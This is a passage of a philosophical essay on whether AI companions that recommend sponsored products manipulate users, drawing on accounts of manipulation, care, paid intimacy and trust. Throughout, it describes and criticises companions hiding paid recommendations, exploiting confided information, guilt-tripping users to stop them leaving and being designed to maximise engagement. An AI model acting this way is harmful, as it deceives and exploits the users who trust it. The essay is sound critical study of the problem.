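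Parmer's account seems more useful for AI companions because it turns a dispute about the nature of manipulation into a fairly concrete question about what kind of interaction Mara joined. A man who walks into a clothes shop knows that the staff want to sell him something, whereas Mara sat down to talk at the end of the day.

### Buss on love and deception

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her argument has two halves. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out the first half, on deception, in three steps:

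1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception doesn't prevent her from making such a choice.
3. So deception doesn't undermine her autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

The second half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. If manipulation offended against autonomy, an autonomous person would have reason to reject it.
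2. But manipulation and deception pervade human life and are often harmless or even valuable. People in love hide their doubts, stage their charms and play hard to get, and romance might not survive without this.
3. An autonomous person would therefore not reject all manipulation, and its wrongness must lie elsewhere.

By this reasoning Mara's autonomy is intact. She bought the boots that she judged to be right for her, and they were.

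Martin and Strudler reply to the first half with a thought experiment. Scientists have put your brain in a vat and feed it experiences, and each morning you "choose" pancakes for breakfast. You see the choice as justified, but it is hard to call it autonomous when there are no pancakes and you have no mouth to eat them with. False beliefs can therefore damage autonomy, though not all of them do. Columbus was wrong about reaching India, but his choice to sail was still his own because he knew he was taking a gamble. Martin and Strudler conclude that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice is her own, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

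Their main example is Johannes in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, who patiently wins Cordelia's love by deceiving her about his own and then abandons her. Cordelia came to accept what he told her without checking it, which gave him part of her decision-making, and he used it against her. Martin and Strudler think that he damaged her autonomy by betraying the trust he had sought, and that this damage can't be measured by counting her false beliefs.

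Mara's case is much milder than Cordelia's. Mara is wrong about the adviser, not the boots, and if she learned of the fee she could still choose the same pair, whereas the brain in the vat can't go on choosing pancakes. The point about trust applies better to her case. She asked and took the answer instead of comparing six pairs, and the company had spent a year giving her reasons to do that.

Martin and Strudler accept that people may sometimes deceive the innocent. In one of their cases, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, so she asks a friend to get him to the airport on some pretext. The husband trusts the friend and the friend lies to him, yet nobody has done wrong. Martin and Strudler call this puzzling. Part of the answer may be that the husband, once he knows, is glad of the trick as well as the result. Mara probably would not be glad of the silence, even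 though she would be glad of the boots.

The second half of Buss's argument depends on how much manipulation people accept from those who court them. Eric Cave argues in *Sexual liberalism and seduction* that some seduction is presumptively immoral on grounds of autonomy, even when it involves no force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperation. His *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* opens with a self-styled master of "speed seduction" who asks a waitress questions that revive her memories of being attracted to someone, links those feelings to his own gestures, and then repeats the gestures. Hardly anyone would call this an ordinary part of romance. Barton (2017), in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*, doubts Cave's explanation that bad seduction differs from good because it hampers rational mental capacities, since he thinks no mental capacity is rational in itself. Even if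 he is right, the waitress still seems to have a complaint.

Buss is right that people welcome some manipulation, which is a problem for the view that manipulation always violates autonomy. But that doesn't mean they would welcome the same tactics when used to sell them something. Two people flirting usually want something similar, and each can use these tactics on the other. The boot maker wants a sale, not a relationship with Mara, and she can't use the tactics on it in return.

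### The terms of a relationship

Greenspan proposed in 2003 that the problem with manipulation, when there is one, is that it involves unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". People constantly let others influence them, usually without thinking about it. A manipulator abuses this willingness by taking more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice.

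Greenspan's account explains why the same behaviour can be fine in one relationship and objectionable in another. A teacher may show more enthusiasm for a subject than he feels, because motivating students is part of his job. A friend may cheer you up by steering the conversation towards what is going well, without announcing the plan and spoiling the effect. People give teachers and friends some licence to manage their moods, but only for particular purposes. Greenspan illustrates how someone can overstep that licence with the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens' song. If the crew used the opportunity to mutiny, they would betray him even though he had consented to being tied up.

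The terms between a companion's user and its company come partly from marketing, such as Replika's promise of emotional connection, but conduct probably matters more. A companion that asks about its user's worries night after night is behaving like a friend, and she may reasonably allow it what she would allow a friend. That includes coaxing her out for a walk when she is low, but not obviously taking money from a boot maker to answer her question about boots. On Greenspan's account, Mara has a complaint even though the boots are good, because the company used a permission she gave for one purpose to serve another.

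The company might answer that its terms of service mention commercial partners. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, since he could have assigned something worse. Everyone can see what he is doing, but the staff have to treat him as a benefactor, so nobody can discuss who is doing what for whom. Mara is in a similar position if the terms mention commercial partners but the companion goes on talking as though money had nothing to do with its advice. She could ask whether somebody is paying for the advice, but people don't normally ask that of someone who is comforting them.

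Applying all this to companions raises a serious difficulty. The roles of teacher and friend are old, and people roughly know what they allow. Companion companies have existed for only a few years, and they create their users' expectations through their marketing and the behavior they design. If a company advertised "a friend with sponsors" and built a character that behaved accordingly, its users would have much less to complain about. If manipulation were wrong only because it breaks expectations, companies could escape criticism by lowering them. Greenspan's emphasis on fairness partly blocks this, since she thinks even explicit terms can be unfair, depending on the options they leave people and the authority of whoever sets them. But she doesn't say how much power is a fair share, and judgments about companions depend heavily on that.

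### Which defences of advertising survive

Philosophers argued about whether selling is manipulation long before chatbots could sell anything. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with sudden passions for silk shirts, chamber pots and orange squash. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued in the 1980s that advertising can be manipulative when it works by something other than information. But Robert Arrington held in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy, and in 1997 Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its power, though he accepted that some of it is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of this debate also cites Sarah Skwire's warning that critics too readily see manipulation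 when people poorer than themselves buy things the critics wouldn't. Her warning applies to AI companions too, since paying for a virtual boyfriend is no evidence that anybody manipulated the buyer.

One defence is that **audiences know an advertisement when they see one**. Patrick Todd's 2013 encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* explains that wearing cologne on a date isn't manipulative because people who agree to a date know, or should know, that the other person will try to seem attractive, and can be on their guard. The same reasoning applies to billboards and television commercials. It doesn't apply to an undisclosed recommendation from a companion, because Mara doesn't know there is anything to guard against. A clear label restores only part of the defence, because being on guard is harder with a confidant. A television viewer can ignore the commercials and enjoy the film, but Mara can't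 easily be wary of her companion for one sentence and open with it in the next.

The claim that advertising has little power rests on evidence about mass advertising, and Todd gives a reason why that evidence may not apply to companions. Marketers usually address whole groups and know only general facts about human psychology, which may be why their work seems to fall short of manipulation even when it is objectionable. A companion can use what a particular person has told it. Experiments would be needed to show whether companions sell better than billboards, but Phillips's evidence can't show that companions have little power.

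Manipulation can be wrong even when it has little influence. Greenspan describes a colleague who always raises serious business just before your class, looking flustered, so that you will agree without thinking. Eventually you see through this and say no. Greenspan argues that he has still intruded on your deliberation, because you pick up some of his agitation anyway. A company whose companion tried and failed to exploit Mara's trust would have done her less harm, but it would still not have treated her well.

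The defence that **advertising rarely creates desires** holds up best. Mara wanted boots before anyone paid for anything. Nor is a desire suspect just because it comes from outside. Buss points out that nearly all of a person's desires owe something to other people, including the desire for someone she loves. So Galbraith's charge that advertising creates desires largely doesn't apply to version 3, but that is the only charge this defence answers. Todd adapts a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. He creates no new desire, since the drivers still want to reach Pinsk, and Rudinow wouldn't even call it manipulation. But the drivers can still object that he took money to answer their question. Mara is luckier, because her adviser happened to point her the right way.

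### Does intimacy make the same tactic worse?

We can test whether closeness matters in itself by holding the tactic fixed. A shop assistant who takes a secret commission from a boot maker might recommend the same pair to Mara as her companion does, in the same words and for the same fee. Both he and the company behind the companion mislead her about their financial interest. But she has told the assistant only her shoe size, whereas she has confided in the companion for a year and, as people do with friends, stopped checking what it tells her. The company encouraged both habits by offering comfort, then used them to earn a commission. It therefore commits a second wrong by breaking the terms on which she opened up, even if the companion is no more persuasive than the assistant. Noggle noted in 1996 that manipulation makes up a large portion of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones,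 and he didn't treat the closeness as an excuse.

The opposing view is that closeness usually widens what people may do to one another. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not even presumptively bad, because it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where argument would fail. Good friends manage each other's moods all the time, though it would be presumptuous in a stranger. Money needn't change this. Suppose a friend recommends her phone company and forgets to mention that she gets a small credit for each new customer. Most people would shrug, and would probably mind less than if a stranger had done it. On this view, an undisclosed fee is wrong because it misleads, and that is the same fault in a friend as in a stranger. Intimacy may make the tactic more effective, and so more harmful when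 the product is bad, but that harm doesn't arise with Mara's boots, which are good.

The phone company example is persuasive because the credit is incidental to the friendship. If the friend turned out to have started the friendship to sign up customers, anyone would object, however good the phone company was. A companion company falls somewhere between these cases. It built the character to earn money, though it may have meant to do so by providing good company. Cohen's argument therefore works better as a defence of a companion that coaxes Mara out for a walk for her own sake than of one that uses her confidence to collect a fee. For undisclosed selling, the argument that intimacy makes things worse seems stronger, even if the wrong in version 3 is small. That argument would be much weaker against a companion that had behaved like a shop assistant from the first evening, but Mara would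 probably have told that companion much less.

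## What care requires, and whether it can be paid for

Mara told her companion so much because it behaved as though it cared about her. If it did care, in some useful sense of the word, she had good reason to listen when it recommended boots, but much less if the company was only using the appearance of care to sell to her. Philosophers have described care in enough detail to distinguish these cases, although nearly all of them were thinking of people.

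### Caring for someone's own sake

Darwall (2002) argues in *Welfare and Rational Care* that a person's welfare, or what is good for her, is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. This can differ from what she wants herself. A man with depression may accept that an evening with friends would be better for him but not see why that should matter. Anyone who cares about him will still want him to go.

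The definition looks circular, since it is hard to explain caring without mentioning a person's good. Darwall replies that care is a natural psychological state, which we can recognise without defining it. Care explains, for instance, why one person feels sad on another's behalf. One could also object that we want things for people because those things are good for them, not the other way round. Neither objection matters much for judging a companion, because we can still ask what somebody who cared about Mara would want for her, even if nothing in the conversation cares about her.

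People sometimes disagree about the answer. Darwall imagines someone who happily believes that his novel has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this belief is good for him. They could disagree in the same way about a companion that tells a user her mediocre poems are wonderful.

Darwall also separates care from respect. When a toddler refuses broccoli, his parents need only consider what is good for him, but once he grows up, his own choices carry weight even when they are bad for him. A companion that treated Mara with both care and respect would tell her that the sturdier boots were safer, and help her find the lighter pair if she still preferred it.

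Darwall's formula describes what a carer should want, but someone could want all of it for selfish reasons. Frankfurt (2005) addresses this in his account of love, which he treats as one kind of caring. A lover wants the good of the person he loves for that person's own sake, and not only as a means to something else. He takes the person's interests as his own, and nobody else could take that person's place, however similar. Frankfurt holds that love is a matter of the will and that no particular feeling is essential to it. The lover can't help treating the other person's good as a powerful reason to act.

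People often have mixed motives. In a review of Frankfurt's 2004 book *The Reasons of Love*, Quinn questions its claim that parents generally care about small children with no thought of return. Where old people depend on their children, he says, it would be surprising if parents didn't also have that support in mind. Such parents can still love their children. So having something to gain from someone's welfare doesn't rule out caring about her for her own sake. If it did, nobody who was paid to look after people could care about them in that way.

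Love is too high a standard for most paid care. A good nurse would have looked after the next patient just as well, and nobody thinks less of her for it. But we can keep Frankfurt's requirement that the person's good counts for its own sake.

### Attention and response

The ethics of care, a tradition that grew out of work by Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s, starts from relationships rather than rules. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings describes an encounter in which the carer puts her own projects aside long enough to hear what the other person is going through, and what she hears moves her to help. The other person then responds, if only with a sigh of relief. Without some response, Noddings doesn't count it as a caring relation, though she gives the carer credit for trying.

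Seton Bennett argues that an action can be caring even if the recipient doesn't recognise it as such. That seems right, since a friend who persuades your landlord to wait for the rent has done something caring even if you never hear of it. With AI companions, the more likely mistake is to infer care from the recipient's response. Users readily respond to a companion as though it cared, but this doesn't show that the conversation was good for them.

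Noddings also distinguishes the needs a person expresses from the needs others assume that person has. Some teachers decide what their students need before meeting them, while others listen first. A company that decides in advance that its users need more hours of conversation is assuming a need.

Joan Tronto, a political theorist, divides care into attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*. Competence matters because a kind person who gives bad advice hasn't cared well. She uses "responsiveness" to mean considering the other person's situation as that person sees it, and recognising that carers can abuse their position.

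In *The Ethics of Care*, Held (2006) judges care both by how well it meets needs and by its motive. Suppose someone feeds, clothes and hugs a child out of ill will, but the child never notices and grows up admirably sensitive to other people. Held thinks the motive would still matter, because care expresses an attitude as well as meeting needs.

These accounts don't agree on everything, but we can draw a working definition from them. Caring for someone means noticing what she needs, treating her good as a reason to act for her own sake, and acting on that reason competently while paying attention to how she responds.

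### Can a companion care?

In people, three things usually go together: feeling concern, acting reliably for the other person's good, and showing signs of concern, such as a gentle tone or a question about yesterday's interview. An AI companion can do some of these without the others.

Companions display the signs of care. Muldoon and Parke (2025) note in *Cruel companionship* that Replika's maker markets it as "the AI companion who cares", but they maintain that a companion can only simulate emotional connection, never provide it. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, likewise describes companions as simulating a mutual relationship without emotional understanding. Both papers assert this more than they argue for it, and whether software could ever feel anything is an open question. But a companion telling Mara that it was worried about her is poor evidence that it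 was, because the company designed it to produce such sentences.

It is harder to rule out that a companion acts reliably for someone's good. If Frankfurt is right that love needs no particular feeling, something that lacks feeling might still care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Diemut Bubeck's definition, under which care needs no emotional attachment. However, she limits care to face-to-face help with needs that people can't meet themselves, so even a friend who recommended boots to Mara would be providing a service rather than care.

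A companion could notice that Mara sleeps badly before work trips, remember it and give her sensible advice. It would still fall short of Frankfurt's standard, which holds that someone who loves a person suffers when that person is harmed. As far as anyone knows, a companion doesn't suffer. Noddings's account is also hard to apply, because a companion has no projects of its own to put aside, though the company behind it does. Whether Mara's needs come first therefore depends on the company, which can change that with a software update.

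Held doubts that machines can replace much of the labour of care, because that labour is part of a relationship. Muldoon and Parke add that users lose the chance to care for someone in return. This is a loss, but the help users receive may still be care. Noddings expects people in mature relationships to take turns caring for each other, but she also recognises caring relations without such turn-taking, such as those between doctors and patients.

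A companion probably can't care in the full sense, but it can act for a person's good, and some designs seem better suited to doing so reliably. Bhat describes Woebot, a mental-health chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which often reminded users that it wasn't human and referred people at high risk to professionals. CarynAI, an imitation of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, charged a dollar a minute for the company of an AI girlfriend. Woebot displayed less affection and may well have done its users more good, though Bhat compares how the two chatbots worked, not how their users fared.

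The commercial question depends mostly on this reliability. Even if researchers discovered that Mara's companion was fond of her, that would be little comfort while it still had to recommend whichever boots earned the highest fee. A nurse who feels nothing at the end of a night shift but still checks the dose twice is looking after her patient. A payment from a boot maker can change a companion's recommendations whether or not the companion feels anything, and outsiders can check recommendations far more easily than feelings.

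The signs of concern matter indirectly, because they lead Mara to expect reliable help and so to trust the companion. If Held is right, motive also matters. But the motives we can investigate are those of the people who built and run the companion, so Held's point gives us a reason to ask why the company made it behave as it does.

### What money does to care

Nurses, childminders and therapists all care for a living. Held's defence of good will as a motive leaves room for whatever further interest a carer needs to do the work. Noddings distinguishes caring from caregiving, which is work that people may do with or without pay and with or without caring. Her example of someone who does it without caring is the tyrannical nurse in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. She adds that many people, perhaps most, learn to care by doing such work, so a paid job can also teach someone to care.

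Pay may still change what care means. Held discusses an example from Sara Ruddick, in which a father hands his small child to a worker at a day-care centre. Each of them hugs and reassures the child. The father does this because of his relationship with the child, whereas the worker probably has a relationship with the child because of the work. This difference is not a criticism of the worker.

In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the best-known study of how employers use workers' feelings, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild examined flight attendants. She called their work emotional labour because the airline paid them to manage their own feelings so that passengers would feel looked after. An attendant could put on a smile, which Hochschild called surface acting, or work on herself until she felt friendly, which she called deep acting. The airline profited from the friendliness in both cases,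 and Hochschild worried that workers would lose touch with what they really felt.

Much of that worry is about the worker, and as far as anyone knows, an AI companion has no inner life to damage. But a company still decides how much warmth the customer gets, and does so for profit. The airline could ask its staff to smile, but it couldn't rewrite their personalities overnight, and passengers spent only the length of a flight with them.

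In *The Purchase of Intimacy*, Zelizer (2005) argues that critics of managed feeling make too much of authenticity. She says people don't have one real self that they either express or hide, because they properly feel and act differently with a child than with a lover. She adds that pretending can even be a duty, as it sometimes is for nurses with dying patients. This is partly persuasive. A nurse who hides her disgust while changing a dressing is being kind, because she does it for the patient's sake. We can't assume the same of a company that designs a companion to seem delighted by every message.

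Zelizer argues that people constantly mix money and intimacy, and take great trouble to match each payment to the right relationship. Her main target is the belief that the two belong to separate, hostile worlds and corrupt each other on contact. She also rejects the opposite view, that intimacy involving money is just another market. She describes a case in which money, rather than corrupting a relationship, was some of the best evidence for it. Margaret Cruz's partner of nearly twenty years, Patricia McAneney, died in the attack on the World Trade Center. A federal fund paid compensation to McAneney's brother, and Cruz sued him for a share. To show how close the couple had been, she pointed to their shared mortgage, joint credit cards and life insurance. The judge refused to dismiss her claim.

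Zelizer calls a relationship intimate to the extent that it depends on knowledge or attention that isn't widely available to other people, so she includes hairdressers and their customers as well as husbands and wives. Intimacy in this sense doesn't imply care, since an abuser may know his victim very well.

Her discussion of psychotherapy is the most relevant to companions. An American guide for therapists that she quotes accepts ordinary fees but discourages barter and special billing, and warns that even free or discounted treatment can cause trouble. It also considers it a violation for a therapist to profit from a patient's inside information about an investment. By this standard, therapists may charge for treatment but may not also profit from what patients tell them. A companion company that sells subscriptions resembles a therapist who charges a fee. If it lets a boot maker pay to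 reach Mara because she has confided that she hikes, it starts to resemble a therapist who profits from a patient's investment information.

Revaluing Care's *Buying Care*, a reply to Zelizer, accepts her criticism of hostile worlds and agrees that many transactions combine calculation and affection, but is less optimistic about how the mixture is changing as markets expand. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a reason for concern in her argument against surrogacy contracts, which Held quotes. Anderson says that parents hold their rights over a child in trust and must use them for the child's sake, but in a surrogacy contract the mother gives up her rights for payment, as though they were property. She argues that the contract replaces some of the norms of parental love with market norms, which damages something valuable even if everyone involved has agreed.

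Mara is an adult and nobody is selling her, so the argument applies to her only by analogy. But the company has a good deal of power over her evenings, and we can ask whether it uses that power for her sake or treats it as an asset. Anderson's point survives Zelizer's criticism because it doesn't depend on the idea that money taints care. A foster parent who receives an allowance can still hold authority over a child in trust.

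Held goes further, arguing that because a corporation has to put economic gain first, market norms shouldn't prevail in fields such as health care and child care, even where the market is fair and efficient. This would count against most existing companion services, however well companies ran them. It is a good argument for public alternatives, but a less convincing one against a commercial companion for someone who has nobody else to talk to at one in the morning. Muldoon and Parke themselves describe companies as filling a gap left by shrinking public services.

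Muldoon and Parke criticize AI companions by adapting the idea of "cruel optimism" from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for attachments that promise happiness but obstruct it. In what they call "cruel companionship", a lonely person becomes attached to a companion that can't return the attachment. Constant affirmation draws her in, the company keeps control of the character, and the companion may take up time and effort she would otherwise have given to other people. Muldoon and Parke call the underlying problem the engagement–wellbeing paradox, because a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve.

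Their article is theoretical and draws on other people's studies, and they accept that not every user suffers in this way and that the interests of company and user can overlap. The incentive they describe also exists in other services. A physiotherapist who charges by the session earns more from patients who recover slowly, but most physiotherapists still try to help their patients recover. Physiotherapy, however, has a natural end, and everyone knows roughly what success looks like. A companion subscription has neither safeguard, so an incentive that does little harm in a clinic could do more here.

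### Earning a living by caring, and caring in order to sell

Money can affect both whether someone provides care and what the carer says. Without wages there would be few nurses on the ward, and without subscriptions or some other income there would be no AI companions. A nurse ordinarily earns her living by caring for patients, but if she received a bonus for each prescription of a particular drug, her kindness, real or feigned, would become part of selling it.

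The two can look identical from the outside, because the sponsored drug may be the right one. They differ in what would have happened if the patient's good had conflicted with the sale. A companion can be tested by asking **whether it would say the same thing if that cost the company a sale**. The test keeps everything about Mara the same and changes only who profits. Perhaps the best boots come from a maker who pays the company nothing, or her old pair only needs new soles. If the companion would still tell her so, its advice depends on her good and not on the company's income.

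None of these philosophers proposes the test, but it follows fairly naturally from Frankfurt. If someone's good is a reason for its own sake, it should remain a reason when serving it stops being profitable. The test also resembles Klenk's condition for avoiding manipulation, which is that the influencer would have dropped the method if it revealed no reasons. In this test, however, the hypothetical change is in who makes money rather than in what the method reveals.

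A salaried nurse usually passes this test. She tells a patient when he is well enough to go home, even though the hospital could bill for another night, and her wage is the same either way. If her manager penalised early discharges and she began finding reasons to keep patients in, she would fail the test, even if she was fond of them.

The hairdresser who recommends shampoo is less predictable. She knows her customer's hair and probably a lot about his personal life, and she earns a commission on the shampoo she sells. She passes if she would tell him when a cheap supermarket brand would work just as well, and fails if she tells every customer to buy the expensive bottle. A regular customer can often judge this himself, because over the years he will have noticed whether she ever recommends things she doesn't sell.

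In version 2 of the boots example, the maker pays, Mara learns this from a clear label, and the boots suit her. This description fits two arrangements, and the test gives a different result for each. The company might let the companion choose boots on their merits and afterwards collect a commission from any maker that offers one. That advice passes, because Mara would have received it even if the best pair had earned the company nothing. Or the maker might have bought the recommendation and happened to make a suitable boot. That advice fails, because the companion would have named the same boot even if a rival's had been better for her.

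A recommendation can fail the test without being manipulative. An honest advertisement isn't an act of care and doesn't have to be, so version 2 can still be legitimate persuasion if Mara understands it as an advertisement.

The test is easier to apply to software than to people. Engineers could give a companion the same chat history with different sponsors and compare the answers, whereas nobody can rerun a conversation with a hairdresser. This would work even for version 6, in which a trained system arrived at the timing and wording without anyone choosing them, because the test doesn't depend on intent.

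The test gives some wrong answers. The nurse in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* passes, since she has nothing to sell and would treat her patients just as badly if she had. So does a companion that recommends terrible boots without any profit motive. Passing shows only that a sale isn't distorting the advice. Care also requires attention, competence and respect, which the test doesn't check for. A companion that refused, for Mara's own good, to help her buy the lighter boots would pass if the company lost money by it, even though it was treating her like a child.

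The test can also be too harsh. A hairdresser who is behind on her rent may give biased advice about shampoo and still care about her customers, and almost anyone would do the same if honesty cost enough. It makes more sense to ask how large a loss a seller would accept to keep her advice honest than to expect her to accept any loss at all. Sellers can also fail the test out of ignorance. An assistant in a small outdoor shop may recommend only the boots in stock because those are the ones he knows.

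The most serious error concerns the relationship as a whole. A companion could give Mara impartial advice about every product she mentioned, and pass each time, while the company designed everything else about it to keep her talking. Muldoon and Parke's complaint would still apply, because it isn't about any particular recommendation. To catch this, one would have to examine time as well as sales, including whether the companion would encourage Mara to spend the evening with a friend if the company would lose an evening's use.

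## Trust between users and companions is one-sided

Engineers could check whether a companion would give the same advice if it cost the company a sale, but Mara sees only her own conversation, so she has to take the advice on trust. Moral philosophers wrote little about trust before Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier explained how trusting people differs from merely relying on them and proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent.

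### Trust and reliance

Someone who trusts another person relies on that person's goodwill. She gives them an opportunity to harm her and expects them not to take it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, not his goodwill, when they used his regular routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them.

People often both rely on and trust the same person. Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves. She may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while this doesn't cost him money.

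Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something she cares about, and the other has some discretion in looking after it. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend trusts the friend to listen and keep them private, but usually not to start fixing her life. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple also goes beyond what the parents entrusted to him, however kindly he means it. Mara entrusted her companion with an account of her bad weeks at work, and later with a question about boots, but she never asked anyone to put that account to commercial use.

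Discretion also makes abuse hard to notice. A plumber trusted to decide what needs doing can pass off unnecessary work as an honest judgement. If five pairs of boots would suit Mara and the companion recommends one, she can't tell from the answer whether it chose that pair because of a fee.

As far as anyone knows, the companion has no goodwill to rely on. Baier says people can trust firms as well as individuals, so Mara's trust could be in the company. But Mara probably never decided to trust a company. Baier observes that trust usually grows slowly, without a decision, and that people can trust without realising it. Mara came to trust a character, but only the company behind it can honour or betray that trust.

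### Baier's test

Baier's main example is a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife. Suppose he counts on her fear of poverty to keep her dutiful, or she counts on his failing to notice that she is raising the children to reject his values. Either arrangement could last for years, but it would start to break down once the other person understood it. Baier concludes that a trusting relationship is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Ignorance and gullibility usually don't survive this knowledge, but love and professional pride usually do. A nurse who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work may well take more pride in it.

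A subscription service can pass the test, but only if its users would still renew after learning what the company relies on to keep them. If Mara renews because she enjoys the conversations and thinks they are worth the money, the company could tell her that it depends on this and lose nothing. It would fail if it relied on her forgetting the renewal date, or on her believing that the character would be lonely without her. She would probably stop believing this if she read an internal memo about how well the belief kept users subscribed.

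A company that earns its money from sales will find it harder to pass. In version 3 of the boots example, where the maker's payment is secret, the company relies on Mara's assumption that her adviser has nothing to gain, which she would drop if she knew about the payment. Version 2, which has a clear label, passes if the company relies on good boots and on Mara's ability to weigh a paid recommendation. But the boot maker may be paying extra because a year of confiding in the companion makes Mara less likely to question it. In that case, the company is relying on her reduced caution, and the label doesn't tell her that.

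Baier's test also catches what the lost-sale test misses, such as a company that keeps Mara subscribed through guilt.

Baier called her test tentative and had several worries about it. It assumes that people mind when others exploit their fear or ignorance. If they don't, she admits, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass. A lonely user might read the memo and renew without objecting because she has nobody else to talk to, and her renewal would be poor evidence that the company treats her well. The test also covers only two parties at a time, but Mara's case involves a boot maker as well.

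Baier's last worry is that examining healthy trust can destroy it, so it may be wiser to wait for some distrust before applying the test. This is good advice for a marriage but works less well for a companion with hidden sponsors, because the company's secrecy keeps users from having any reason for distrust.

### What each side can lose

Trust between unequal parties can be decent, as when infants trust their parents long before they can judge them. But Baier thinks we can't assess trust without considering how much power each side has and what each would lose if the relationship broke down. Parents are far stronger than a small child, but the child can hurt them too. Mara has much less power over the company behind her companion than a child has over its parents.

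Mara does nearly all the disclosing, whereas friends usually take turns. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies social penetration theory to companions. The theory holds that people grow closer by repeatedly sharing personal information. A companion can take its turn by mentioning a childhood fear, but the fear is invented, so sharing it exposes nobody. What Mara tells the companion could embarrass her or help someone sell her something. Hwang and colleagues note that people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, partly because a chatbot never seems annoyed or judgmental.

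The company can also keep everything Mara wrote last March, most of which she will forget. Its staff could search a year of conversations for every evening she mentioned money, while a human friend with a good memory might recall two or three.

If Lott and Hasselberger (2025) are right, only the user can be hurt in a conversation with an AI companion. *With Friends Like These* argues that a person can't be a friend to an AI agent, because friendship means caring about the other's good for its own sake, and it makes no sense to care about an AI agent in that way. Users may feel otherwise. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 working paper in which Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, discusses why. He argues that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users start to feel responsible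 for them. Mara might believe her companion is as vulnerable as she is, and hold back a complaint to spare its feelings.

When a user leaves, the company loses one account among many, but the user can lose much more. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology. Companies sometimes make leaving more painful. According to Neuroscience News, Character.AI showed a message to people deleting their accounts saying they would lose "the love we shared", and some companions try to make users feel guilty for ending a conversation.

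Users may overestimate how much they would lose by leaving a platform, however. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who move a companion to another company's platform to preserve the relationship. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 companion users to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users' perceptions of it and of their own companions were converging. This suggests that people bring much of the relationship with them, though it doesn't show that these users would have accepted the chatbot as a replacement.

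### The fake friend dilemma

The company can read what Mara wants in her own words, though she can't see its contracts with advertisers. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) calls the resulting problem the "fake friend dilemma", which arises when users think a conversational agent is acting in their best interest while it has other goals.

Erickson illustrated this with a fictional user who asks ChatGPT for help with symptoms of depression. In the mildest example, an advert for mattresses appears below an ordinary reply, where the user can recognise it. Other replies work a product into the advice. One recommends a "refreshing Pepsi", another names the antidepressant Lexapro, and the most extreme suggests Grey Goose vodka for a quick boost. In another example, the chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that Pepsi is the user's favourite soft drink, which makes it hard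 to tell an advert from a thoughtful remark. ChatGPT produced these replies because Erickson wrote prompts to elicit them, so they show what such advertising could look like but are not evidence that anyone was selling it at the time.

Erickson draws on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research, to explain the danger. People become more sceptical when they know that someone is trying to persuade them, so an advertiser gains if they don't notice.

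*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea from advertising to political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance, and treats trust as a source of unequal power. Its version covers any agent that appears supportive while pursuing goals "misaligned with the user's own". This explains why kindness can be a poor guide to whose interests an adviser serves, but it seems too broad as a test for wrongdoing. Baier's shopkeeper also has a goal that his customers don't share, and they can reasonably trust him anyway. The problem arises when the company's goal would change what the companion tells Mara and she has no way of knowing.

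"Dilemma" is also a slightly odd name for a mistake about someone's motives, though Mara does face a real dilemma. The company can exploit her trust, but being wary would spoil the comfort.

### When a company changes the companion overnight

A user can adjust a companion's behaviour with instructions, but the company can replace the model that produces it. A Harvard-led study by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* examined two such changes, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found warm, with the reportedly colder and less flattering GPT-5.

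The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. They classified the emotions in posts from the 30 days before and after each update, and looked for explicit mentions of loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum, and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, roughly 20 percent of those about Replika and 15 percent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

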